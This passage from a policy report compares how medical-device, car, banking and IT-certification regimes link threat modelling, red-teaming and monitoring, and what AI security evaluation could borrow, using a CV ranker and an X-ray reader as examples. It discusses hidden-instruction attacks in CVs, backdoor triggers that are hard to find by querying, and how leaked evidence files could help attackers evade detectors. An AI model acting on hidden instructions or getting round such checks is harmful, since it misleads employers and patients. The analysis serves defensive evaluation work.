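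This does not determine whether a change is also a substantial modification that legally requires a new conformity assessment. The trigger works only if the supplier tells the provider about the update.

### What would separate activities lose?

If four competent teams did the same work without exchanging results, they would still get some of the same results. A good red team would probably think of white text even without a threat list, and the detector would still find most of the hidden instructions. The engineers would still repair the PDF program if the red team told them about the text behind the picture.

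The effect on the acceptance level would be worse. Without the threat list or data from real CVs, the red team wouldn't know whether to expect one attack a year or a thousand, so it would have little reason to choose 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 20. The assessor might see a report of 3,000 failed attacks without learning that they covered only 20 combinations or that an earlier run had failed.

The damage would be greatest in the steps after release. Monitoring staff might discover a new hiding method and deal only with that one CV, while the red team kept testing the four old methods. When the supplier changed the language model, nobody would have a record that the evidence for entry 12 depended on the old one. The file would still contain 3,000 trials without a successful attack, and a reader could reasonably believe the ranker was secure.

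A small provider could avoid most of these losses by identifying this threat as number 12 in the test plan, the assurance case, the alerts and the list of changes, and by making one person responsible for keeping all four up to date.

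## What do medical devices, cars, banks and certified IT products show?

Regulators in other fields already link some of the four activities, so their experience is the closest thing to a test of a single framework. US rules for medical devices connect the threat model to testing and later repairs. A UN regulation on cars combines an audit of the manufacturer, approval of the vehicle and yearly reports. European bank supervisors use intelligence about real attackers to direct red teams. Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, has run since about 2000 and has the best data on results, which are mixed.

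### Medical devices

Since March 2023, section 524B of the main American law on food, drugs and medical devices has set security duties for "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Before selling one, the manufacturer must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, and a list of the device's software components. It must also have processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and must provide regular patches. The FDA considers any device with a USB port able to connect to the internet, so the X-ray reader would almost certainly qualify if the hospital's supplier sold it in the United States.

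The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) explains what evidence the manufacturer should submit. The threat model should cover everything from the supply chain to the device's disposal, and the FDA suggests assuming that an attacker controls the hospital's network. The manufacturer should then test its protections against these threats, and a report should let the FDA trace each threat to the risk assessment, the software components and the tests. For the X-ray reader, if the threat model includes altered images, the manufacturer could add a digital signature to each image and would then test whether the reader rejects an image with a false signature. The FDA reads this linked evidence before the device goes on sale.

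The FDA also asks that a report on an attack test state the testers' independence and expertise, and the test's scope, duration and methods. If outside testers did the work, the manufacturer should submit their original report. After release, the manufacturer should keep testing at regular intervals, for example yearly, and record what share of vulnerabilities it has patched, how long each patch took to write and how long it took to reach the devices in use. The last figure matters because a patch that takes a week to write may take a year to reach every hospital.

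The guidance is not binding, but section 524B is, and a manufacturer that neglects the required processes or patches commits a prohibited act.

According to *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, the FDA recommends that threat models for AI devices add data poisoning, model theft and inputs designed to fool the model. The recommended list also includes bias and gradual loss of performance, which may occur without an attacker. Covering attacks and these other problems in one document should help monitoring staff work out why the X-ray reader's accuracy has fallen.

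### Approving changes in advance

The FDA also has a procedure, called a predetermined change control plan, for AI devices that will change after sale. *A decade of review in global regulation and research* traces it to a 2019 FDA discussion paper. According to *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, the plan describes the changes, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The AI Act's rule on changes declared in advance works similarly.

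*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes how the maker of Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, retrained it under an approved plan, using separate patients for training and testing. The new version had to meet the targets set for the original for detecting the disease and for correctly clearing patients who don't have it. The maker also had to show that the new version performed no worse than the old one in subgroups of patients.

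These targets cover diagnosis but not attacks. A retrained X-ray model could find as many tumours as before but be easier to fool with altered pixels. A change plan for a high-risk AI system should therefore include both accuracy and attack tests, with a limit for each.

Few manufacturers use these plans so far. Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, only 28 had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Just over half of those 28 were in radiology, so some products like the X-ray reader already use these plans. The study relied on public summaries, which mentioned cybersecurity for 91 of the 168 devices. The manufacturers of the other 77 may still have given the FDA security evidence, but hospitals could not tell this from the summaries.

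There is little evidence on whether the American rules work. *Cybersecurity vulnerability analysis of medical devices purchased by national health services* found that 42 per cent of the attacks it analysed could be carried out remotely and that 92 per cent were of low complexity. These figures could serve as a baseline. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* examines the FDA's security warnings, but only qualitatively. Neither study compares devices from before and after section 524B, so neither shows whether linking the threat model to the tests has made devices harder to attack.

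The comparison with AI is weakest on repairs. A manufacturer can usually patch an outdated software component, and the time this takes is a fair measure of how well the manufacturer responds. Nobody has a complete fix for adversarial examples or prompt injection, so patch time would be a poor measure of how well a provider responds to a weakness in the model itself. The provider could instead report how long it took to add a protection elsewhere in the system and how many attacks still succeeded afterwards.

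### Cars

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), issued by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), applies to cars and most other road vehicles with electronic controls. It has covered all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024, and new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*. Each participating country appoints an authority to enforce it.

The approval authority first audits the vehicle manufacturer's security management, which must cover development, production and the years until the last vehicle of the type is off the road. The certificate is valid for at most three years. To get a vehicle type approved, the manufacturer must then assess the risks to that type, including every threat listed in the regulation, and test its protections. The authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle, alone or with the manufacturer, concentrating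 on the risks that the assessment rated high.

This approach uses the manufacturer's threat analysis to direct the tests, which gives the manufacturer some influence over them. If the CV ranker's provider rated hidden text as a low risk, an authority using this approach might spend its time testing the login page instead. The regulation reduces this danger by letting the authority test other risks too, and by requiring it to refuse approval if the manufacturer overlooked a listed threat.

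After approval, the manufacturer must report to the authority at least once a year. The report covers the results of monitoring, including new attacks, and confirms that the protections still work. The authority checks the report and can demand repairs. If the manufacturer's response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the management certificate, and the manufacturer may then also lose its approvals for individual vehicle types. The yearly confirmation covers products that stay the same while attackers improve, a situation in which the AI Act requires no new conformity assessment.

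The regulation also deals sensibly with differences between authorities. Before granting its first approval, each authority must tell the others which methods and minimum performance levels it uses. The others have 14 days to comment, and if they can't agree, a UN working party decides on a common interpretation. Notified bodies that assess AI could do the same with attack tests. If one required two days of skilled attacks on an X-ray reader and another required twenty, they would at least discover the difference before hospitals relied on both results.

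The regulation describes procedures, not results, so none of this proves that approved cars are harder to attack. The yearly reports would be valuable evidence, but they go to the authority, and the reporting clause doesn't require anyone to publish them.

Some duties may also be hard to enforce once production has ended. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, records a request for the UN working party to clarify the legal basis of such duties and which authority they concern. The same could happen with AI if a provider stops selling a CV ranker but employers keep using it.

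AI providers also have less control over their suppliers. Only vehicle manufacturers can get approval under Regulation 155, so they have to identify the risks from their suppliers and pass on security requirements, as the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* explains. A large car maker is an important customer for many of its suppliers and can insist on its terms, but the CV ranker's small provider may be unable to do so.

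Car makers must also notify the authority of every change that affects a vehicle's security performance, and the authority decides whether to test again. Under the same rule, the CV ranker could require twelve notifications a year if its language model changes every month. An authority responsible for hundreds of AI systems would struggle to read that many for each one.

### Banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers financial firms' resilience to computer failures and attacks. It requires firms that authorities select to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. In these tests, hired attackers imitate the criminals or hostile states most likely to target the firm. According to Regulation Tomorrow, the European Central Bank (ECB) is the responsible authority for the most significant banks.

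The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) describes how to run such a test. It is guidance, and only DORA and its technical standards are binding, as the ECB (2025) notes in its guide for significant banks. A test has these main stages:

1. An outside company spends four to six weeks studying the bank and its likely attackers, looking for leaked passwords, exposed systems and other useful information.
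2. It proposes attack scenarios, and the bank's small control team chooses at least three. Together they must cover attacks on availability, on the integrity of data and on confidentiality.
3. The red team takes two or three weeks to turn the scenarios into a test plan, which the authority has to approve.
4. The team attacks the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks.
5. The test ends with a closure phase, and supervisors follow the repairs.

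The bank's security staff don't know about the test, so it shows whether they notice the attack and how they respond. A single exercise therefore covers threat modelling, red-teaming and monitoring, which none of the other fields connects so directly.

TIBER-EU also allows for attacks that the threat intelligence doesn't cover. One of the three scenarios may be a "scenario-X", based on techniques that nobody has yet seen or on another threat that matters to the bank. This addresses the worry that testers who start from a threat model will look only for the threats it includes. Real attackers may have months to prepare, so the bank can also give the red team some access or information to save time. The CV ranker's provider could similarly show testers the wording of its instructions to the language model, so that they don't spend a week guessing it.

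A TIBER-EU test has no pass or fail result, so a bank has less reason to hire lenient testers. Lenient testing is one of the dangers of making attack tests part of an approval.

DORA TLPT, a website with no named author, says that banks and other firms had completed more than 100 TIBER-EU tests before DORA applied. That count doesn't show how many tests found serious weaknesses, how often the security staff noticed the attack or whether firms did better in their second test. Figures on these results would be more useful, and supervisors could publish them without naming any bank.

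A test of this kind would be too slow for most AI systems. Its stages take at least 18 to 21 weeks, during which the CV ranker's language model would change four or five times. The model would change about 36 times before the next test three years later. The method also suits large organisations best. The ECB designed it for firms that matter to the whole financial system and already have mature IT, whereas an employer with two recruiters has no security team to test without warning.

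Testing a live system is also riskier when it makes decisions about people. If a red team submits fake CVs for a real job, one of them may take an applicant's place on the shortlist, and altering real patients' X-rays would be indefensible. To test the CV ranker, the employer could create a mock vacancy that only the testers apply for. The fake CVs would then pass through the real system and reach the real recruiters without harming anyone. Testers of the X-ray reader would need images of artificial patients, kept clearly separate from medical records.

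### Certified IT products

Common Criteria certifies products such as operating systems, network equipment and smartcards. As *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) explains, the vendor first writes a Security Target, a document that sets out the evaluation's scope and the product's security requirements. A private testing laboratory checks the vendor's evidence against this document, runs its own tests and looks for vulnerabilities. A national body then issues the certificate, often with an overall assurance level that rises with the depth of the evaluation.

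In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) built software that matched 5,356 certificates, of which 1,631 were active, with the US government's database of known vulnerabilities. They cite earlier work that found certification takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

The team found at least one known vulnerability for 88 active certificates (5.4 per cent) and 274 archived ones (7.4 per cent). These shares are probably too low, because many flaws never enter the database. Smartcard makers rarely use it, so the team left smartcards out of most of the analysis. Some matches may also be wrong. The team checked a sample by hand and found that 89 per cent of the product matches were correct. Without a comparison group of uncertified products, the shares can't show whether certification helps.

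About 59 per cent of the vulnerabilities became public after the product's certification. Some of these are unavoidable, since no laboratory can find every flaw. The other 41 per cent were already public, though the vendor may have patched some of them in the certified version. Buyers often can't tell, because the public documents seldom list the patches a product contains.

Janovsky and colleagues also looked for a correlation between the strictness of an evaluation and the vulnerabilities that became public while the certificate was valid. The table gives some of their results. Zero means no correlation, and a figure closer to −1 means stricter requirements were more consistently associated with fewer or less severe vulnerabilities.

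| Requirement | Number of vulnerabilities | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Keeping track of versions and components | −0.08 | −0.35 |

Stricter evaluation was associated with somewhat less severe vulnerabilities but hardly fewer of them. The overall level, which buyers are most likely to look at, had no clear relationship with the number of vulnerabilities. The link with severity may not be causal, since vendors who pay for a stricter evaluation may be more careful anyway. It is still the best evidence from any of these fields that thorough testing and record-keeping help.

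A certificate can also mislead when the evaluation behind it excludes some threats. Janovsky and colleagues mention a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that no attacker could connect a malicious device to its local network. They also cite a study of a certified version of Windows whose evaluation assumed that users were well managed and not hostile. Similarly, a CV ranker would do very well in an evaluation that assumed honest applicants, even if dishonest ones could manipulate it. The laboratories have little reason to challenge such assumptions, because the vendors pay them.

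Common Criteria is weakest after certification. A certificate covers one fixed configuration, but vendors can make minor changes through "maintenance updates" without repeating the full evaluation. The team read 25 of these updates for products with new vulnerabilities. One fixed three flaws three years after certification, although all three had been public before it. In several others, a vulnerability was declared outside the scope of the certificate, and the reasons were given only in a confidential report.

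Certificates also did little to help people find out whether a flaw in a shared component affected them. In 2017, researchers discovered that a software library in chips made by Infineon generated weak encryption keys. An Austrian organisation warned EU governments in June, but its memo named two products from another company. Estonia, whose identity cards used the same library on a different chip, learned of the danger only in early September, shortly before elections in which people could vote online with those cards. The team's software later linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 more that referred to them. But an automatic search starting from the products in the memo would still have missed Estonia's cards, and an expert had to realise that the library was the common factor.

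The same could happen with several AI systems that share a language model. A list of models and versions would reveal the connection, but a list of the companies that supplied each product might not.

The comparison with AI is limited here too, because Common Criteria evaluates a product that stays the same. A year-long evaluation of such a product can still be useful when it ends, but one of the CV ranker would be out of date before the laboratory finished. Vulnerability databases are also organised by product and version, while a new wording that gets past a language model may work on many products and fail unpredictably on each of them. A similar study of certified AI systems would therefore need repeated attack tests as well as a database.

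### Which features could AI evaluation borrow?

| Feature | Field | How it might work for the CV ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing each threat to its tests and repairs | Medical devices | One number identifies hidden text in the threat list, the test report and the alerts |
| Approving changes in advance | Medical devices | A new language model can go into use if it stays within set limits on accuracy and attack success |
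| Confirming each year that protections still work | Cars | The provider tests new ways to hide text even if the ranker hasn't changed |
| Basing scenarios on real attackers | Banks | Testers copy tricks found in real CVs and add one that nobody has seen |
| Naming shared components | Certified IT products, as a lesson from the Infineon case | The file gives the exact language model and version |

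Tracing threats, studying real attackers and naming components should transfer most easily to high-risk AI systems. A provider can do all three without an outside body, and they help its engineers as well as an assessor.

Advance approval and yearly confirmation depend more on an outside body. The FDA approves a medical device's change plan, and a national authority reads a car maker's yearly report. The CV ranker's provider assesses its own system, so it would approve its own plan and might have nobody to send its yearly confirmation to. An authority could instead ask for a random sample of plans and confirmations each year. The X-ray reader already has a notified body, which could check its plan and confirmation.

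Long evaluations that end in a single level look much less suitable for AI systems, because the systems change so often. The Common Criteria data also suggest that buyers wouldn't learn much from the level about how many vulnerabilities to expect.

For medical devices, cars and banks, the argument for joining the activities is still based more on sensible procedures than on measured results. AI regulators could collect such results if they start early. The duties for systems like the CV ranker begin in December 2027, so an authority could have independent testers attack a sample of these systems before that date and again a year later. The second test should use both the original attacks and new ones.

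## What stands in the way?

The CV ranker's provider might be unable to produce linked evidence even if it accepted every argument for doing so. Another company trained the language model and updates it every month. There is no agreement on how secure a ranker should be, and few people are qualified to judge. Most of these obstacles have a proposed remedy, but few of the remedies are in use.

### Access to the model

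Testers with black-box access to a model can only send it inputs and read its answers. With white-box access they can also examine its inner workings. Hartmann and colleagues agree with earlier research that black-box access is not enough for an outside audit. The CV ranker's provider has only black-box access, because the language model runs on its supplier's computers.

Backdoors can be hard to find by querying a model alone. Suppose a sequence of three words triggers one, and a tester tries the trillion possible sequences from a list of 10,000 common words. At a million queries a day, the tester would need about 1,400 years on average to find the right one. White-box access lets the tester search the model's parameters for signs of tampering, though it doesn't guarantee success.

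The problem affects many buyers of AI. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research and policy agenda based on the views of more than 20 experts, says that organisations can't reliably assess the security of the companies whose AI they use. But it also cites a World Economic Forum report that found only 37 per cent of organisations had a process for checking the security of AI tools before deployment. Many buyers would therefore have no process for using better access.

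Public authorities have more power than providers to get access to models. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the EU has been able to demand access to the most advanced models since 2 August 2026. The ranker's provider can't make such a demand and depends on its contract with the supplier for access. Outside researchers have no right of access under the AI Act either. Hartmann and colleagues contrast this with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which gives approved researchers access to platform data.

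One technical remedy is confidential computing, which runs software in a protected part of a chip that even the computer's owner can't read. Gekker and colleagues explain that a supplier could use it to run a model on a customer's servers without revealing its parameters. The chip can also produce a cryptographic proof of which code is running. If the proof covered the model file too, the ranker's provider could confirm that the model in use was the one it had tested.

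Microsoft and OpenAI are working on such systems together, as are Amazon and Anthropic. But Gekker and colleagues report that the field lacks common standards for the proofs, and that demonstrations are still far from working products. A proof of which model is running also can't show that its training data was clean.

The provider could instead choose a model whose developer publishes the parameters. It could then inspect them and keep the version it had tested for as long as it liked. This is the easiest remedy to adopt today, but the provider would have to run the model and install the developer's fixes itself, and it still might not know what was in the training data.

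### Models that change during an assessment

Outside assessment of medical devices can be slow. A company press release, *Conformo.ai Launches AI Platform to Help Notified Bodies* (2026), cites a European Commission survey in which 71 per cent of notified bodies said a device certificate takes more than 13 months. If the X-ray reader contained a model that its supplier updated every month, the model would change at least 13 times during a wait that long.

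AI models can improve a great deal in that time. According to Gekker and colleagues, AI systems solved fewer than 14 per cent of a set of real-world coding tasks in early 2024, and the best solved more than 75 per cent by late 2025. Ranking CVs is a different task from coding, but a more capable model may understand hidden instructions that its predecessor could not, as Microsoft's red team found with encoded text. An old security result can therefore become misleading when the model improves.

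Most of the 13 months is waiting time. According to the press release, a reviewer spends an estimated six to ten weeks on a device's technical documents. Much of the rest passes while the notified body asks about gaps in the file and the manufacturer prepares answers. From February 2027, new EU rules will set maximum times for assessing medical devices and limit how often a notified body can stop the clock.

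Conformo.ai sells software to notified bodies, so it has a reason to emphasise delays that its product might reduce. It says the software cuts the time per technical assessment by 21.2 per cent, which would save one or two weeks of a reviewer's time. Even with no wait, a six-week review would take longer than the month between updates.

Gekker and colleagues suggest continuous validation, in which automated checks show whether protections still work between periodic outside audits. They also mention the American nuclear regulator, which stations at least two full-time inspectors at each reactor site. Full-time inspectors would be far too expensive for a CV ranker, but a nightly set of attack tests would be affordable. In July 2026 the agenda still listed frameworks for continuous validation as projects yet to be developed.

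A contract could help sooner by requiring the supplier to keep each old version available for 90 days, so that the ranker's provider could test the new one before switching. The contract would need an exception for emergencies, since the supplier might have to withdraw a version with a serious flaw immediately.

### No agreed level of security

The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but sets no measures or thresholds. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that no single threshold for robustness could work, because robustness isn't a fixed property of a system. An assessor first has to ask which aspect of performance should stay stable, and then under which disturbances.

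They illustrate the first question with two examples. A video filter for children should let very few harmful films through, even if it blocks some harmless ones. A shop's theft detector can raise many false alarms as long as it catches most thieves. The same loss of overall accuracy could therefore be harmless in one system and serious in the other. The answer to the second question depends on the system's use, its data and the type of model. For example, a system that reads scans may need to cope with different scanners and patient sizes, which are irrelevant to a CV ranker.

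Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for shared principles and terms. Separate standards for each field would identify its risks and suitable tests. A shared repository would hold benchmarks and good practices, and providers could add new methods without waiting for the next edition of a standard. The European Commission's request for standards allows sector-specific rules, but Tamponi and colleagues found that the planned standards were still mostly general.

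Even measuring accuracy requires judgement. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8 per cent accuracy. If 200 of 100,000 people have melanoma, an app that tells everyone they are healthy is also 99.8 per cent accurate. Most patients would rather use an app that finds 180 of the 200 cancers and wrongly alarms 1,000 healthy people, although its accuracy is only 98.98 per cent.

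Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices behind any performance figure. The table applies them to the melanoma app and, by extension, to the security of the CV ranker.

| Choice | Accuracy of the melanoma app | Security of the CV ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Which measure to use | Share of cancers found, or share of healthy people correctly cleared | Share of attacks that succeed, or the time a skilled attacker needs |
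| How to balance several measures | Missed cancers against needless alarms | Manipulated shortlists against stolen applicant data |
| What to test on | People who resemble future patients | Attacks that may not exist yet |
| How good is good enough | Depends on the harm from each kind of error | Also depends on how many people attack and how hard they try |

The third choice makes a security score much harder to trust. If the ranker's provider publishes its 20 combinations of hiding method and wording, applicants can try a twenty-first, whereas melanomas don't change their appearance when the app's makers publish their test images. A good accuracy figure doesn't make the security score easier to trust, since accuracy and security can conflict. Tamponi and colleagues cite research in which batch normalisation, a common training technique, made models more accurate but left some of them easier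 to attack.

A European standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, is in preparation. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to describe procedures and leave the difficult choices to providers. The AI Act requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, but the researchers could not establish whether anyone was developing them.

The rules on technical documentation require providers to list their accuracy measures and justify them. In the meantime, providers could explain their security figures in the same way, by stating what the testers knew, how long they worked and why the chosen limit is acceptable. This wouldn't create an agreed level, but buyers could at least see when two providers had measured different things.

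### Too few assessors

The shortage of assessors matters most for the X-ray reader, because a notified body has to assess it. In October 2025 Team-NB, the European association of medical-device notified bodies, warned that a lack of organisations able to review AI devices could hinder the Act (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*).

Team-NB has since said that countries can't begin designating notified bodies under the AI Act until the EU and national governments have adopted further rules, perhaps in early 2027. If that is right, no medical-device assessor can yet have its own designation under the Act. All designations and assessments would have to be completed in less than two years, and Team-NB expects bottlenecks. Its members would have to do some of this work, so they have an interest in an easier procedure, but their existing workload makes the warning credible. Conformo.ai estimates that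 51 active notified bodies have more than 15,000 medical-device applications in progress, or about 300 each.

Biometric systems are slightly further ahead. DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced in March that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it to assess three kinds of biometric AI, and that it was the first certification body to be accredited for this. The accreditation confirms DEKRA's competence, but a member state must also notify the European Commission about the company before DEKRA can act as a notified body.

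The July 2026 amendment includes two remedies. An assessor can use a single application for the AI Act and a product law if the product law provides for one. Existing notified bodies for regulated products may also assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This permission ends in January 2028, more than six months before the duties on medical AI begin. It will therefore help manufacturers that apply early, but later applicants will need a fully designated assessor.

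Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that legislators chose fixed dates for these duties, so the duties will start whether or not enough assessors are ready. Sixteen member states also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming authorities to supervise the Act, according to 72news.ru's *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), a Russian news site's summary of a Politico report. Six of them, including Austria and Belgium, still had not named one in November 2026.

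The number of assessors is only part of the problem. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) question whether procedures borrowed from product law suit AI at all. They work for Germany's accreditation body but write in their own names. Most of the borrowed procedures come from a general set of eight, which the EU uses for products as different as toys and machinery. An assessor who is an expert on lifts may never have judged an attack on a machine-learning model. According to the Future of Life Institute's online guide to the law, the amended Act uses a list of codes for types of AI system to limit what each notified body may assess. This should keep out assessors without the right expertise, but it doesn't increase the number of qualified ones.

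Gekker and colleagues also say that few people combine knowledge of AI, attacks on machine learning and realistic threats, so more people have to be trained first. To protect assessors' independence, they suggest separating audits from consulting, rotating assessors and having outsiders review the quality of their work. The concern about independence is reasonable, since Hartmann and colleagues warn that auditors under contract to a developer may try to please their client.

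The same concern applies to the agenda. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming and audits, and the paper acknowledges that its recommendations could expand the company's market. RAND asked independent reviewers to look for this kind of bias. The agenda also focuses on the most advanced AI systems, so some of its priorities may not suit a CV ranker.

Gekker and colleagues propose research on whether different assessors reach consistent results, and whether organisations with good scores have fewer incidents. Suppose two teams examine the X-ray reader separately. One finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found half of the weaknesses that the first team found, so it probably found about half of the total, which would be about 20. Together the teams found 16, so about 4 remain. The number remaining is probably higher,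 because a weakness that one team finds hard to spot is one the other is likely to miss too. A regulator could run this kind of comparison on a few systems each year before deciding how far to trust a single report.

### Who can afford it

The European Parliament and Council acknowledge that late standards and late national arrangements have made complying with the AI Act more costly than expected, though they don't give a figure.

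Based on review times reported by Conformo.ai, reviewing the X-ray reader would take six to ten weeks of a reviewer's time and cost roughly €48,000 to €80,000, at an assumed €200 an hour. That is 5 to 8 per cent of annual sales for a manufacturer that sells €1 million a year, but less than 0.01 per cent for one that sells €1 billion. The estimate covers the review of all the device's technical documents, not only those on security, and excludes the cost of the manufacturer's own staff.

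Linking evidence adds some work. Suppose an employee of the CV ranker's provider spends one day a week keeping the threat list, test plan and alerts consistent. Over 46 working weeks, at €50 an hour, this costs €18,400 a year. In return, the provider can tell which updates need a full set of attack trials and which need only a short one. With the illustrative figures used earlier, this would save about 21,600 trials a year, worth about €36,000 if a person checked every trial but only about €430 if a program did.

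A provider with automated tests therefore can't expect to recover the cost of linked evidence by running fewer trials. To justify that cost, it would have to value the added security or the sales that good evidence might bring. A large company could also spread the cost over many products built on the same model, which a company with one product can't do.

The July 2026 amendment extends a simplified form of quality management from the smallest companies to all small and medium-sized ones. This reduces paperwork but not the number of attacks that a small provider's product has to withstand. Shared resources might help more. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues rated an open collection of security tools and guidance as the most cost-effective of all their priorities. For CV rankers, an industry group could maintain a shared set of malicious CVs, as long as each provider also tested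 some attacks of its own.

### Who holds the evidence

Buscemi and colleagues describe the evidence needed to check compliance with the AI Act as fragmented across organisations, disciplines and uses. With the CV ranker, three parties each have something that the others need:

| Party | What it has | What it may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Training records, its own attack tests, plans for updates | Knowledge of how employers use the ranker |
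| Ranker's provider | Threat list, attack tests on the ranker, details of the PDF program | Training records and recruiters' final decisions |
| Employer | Real CVs, recruiters' decisions, complaints | Test results and knowledge of current attacks |

A single employer may see too few attacks to recognise a pattern. Suppose 50 employers use the ranker, each receives 2,000 CVs a year, and 100 of the 100,000 CVs contain hidden instructions. Each employer would receive two of these a year on average. If 5 of the 100 use a new hiding method, an average employer would see that method once in ten years. The provider could notice it within months, but only if the employers passed on what they found.

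Employers may hesitate to report hidden text in CVs to the ranker's provider because CVs contain personal data. They could send the hidden text and how the applicant concealed it, without the name or the rest of the CV. The provider could build this reporting into the ranker so that busy recruiters wouldn't have to write a report.

Supervision is also divided. Even when the Commission's AI Office supervises the ranker's provider, national authorities supervise employers outside the provider's group of companies. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act against the provider, the office has up to four months to say whether it will, and the ranker's language model could change four times in that period.

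The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked better sharing of information about incidents and threats second among their priorities, behind a national strategy for deterring attacks on AI. The Commission has also planned guidelines that could clarify who is responsible for what along the AI supply chain, but each party will still need a practical way to send its evidence to the others.

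### Evidence that would help an attacker

A complete evidence file for the CV ranker explains how the PDF program finds hidden text, which attacks have worked and which ones the detector tends to miss. A dishonest applicant who read it could learn how to evade the detector much faster than by experimenting.

It is hard to say how much secrecy protects a system. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on one defence were more successful when they knew its design, but the attacks usually worked without that knowledge too. A provider should therefore assume that attackers will work out most of the design, and focus on hiding weaknesses it hasn't yet fixed.

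Gekker and colleagues call for protocols on sensitive findings as part of government-led red-teaming, which suggests that suitable ones are not yet in general use. For the CV ranker, a simple protocol might give each reader a different part of the file:

- **Buyers and the public** see the kinds of attack tested, the testers' effort, the results and the date.
- **The employer** also learns how to recognise an attack and what to report.
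- **The model supplier** receives every attack that exploits a weakness in its model, and warns other customers.
- **An assessor or authority** can read everything, including failed tests.

Secrecy also makes it easier for a provider to hide bad results. The provider could reduce suspicion by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. If an attack succeeded a year later, an authority could use the fingerprint to check whether the provider had rewritten its old test reports. The fingerprint can't show that the provider reported its results honestly, so someone independent still has to read the reports.

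### Which obstacles would a joined framework ease?

The answer depends on whether the framework links separate pieces of evidence or replaces the separate evaluations with a single scheme.

| Obstacle | Linked evidence | Single scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Leaves it as it is | Could ease it by assessing a model once for many providers |
| Pace | Eases it by showing which tests to repeat | Worsens it if any update puts the overall verdict in doubt |
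| Measurement | Leaves it as it is | Worsens it, because an overall grade needs agreed levels |
| Assessors | Eases it slightly by making files quicker to check | Worsens it if each evaluator must master every method |
| Cost | Worsens it at first; later savings vary | Worsens it, especially for small providers |
| Responsibility | Eases it by establishing who sends what to whom | Eases it by making one evaluator answerable |
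| Disclosure | Worsens it, because more people see sensitive results | Worsens it, because one body may hold many complete files |

Access is the only obstacle where a single scheme has a clear advantage. A large model supplier might ignore a questionnaire from a small software company but agree to one thorough assessment that hundreds of its customers could use. That assessment would cover only the model, so each provider would still have to test its own system.

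Evidence can be linked without being stored in one place, which limits the harm from disclosure. The supplier, the provider and the employer could each keep their own records. The shared file would contain only a reference to each record, its fingerprint and the name of someone who can grant access. An attacker who stole the file would learn which tests the parties had carried out, but would still have to break into three organisations to read all the results.
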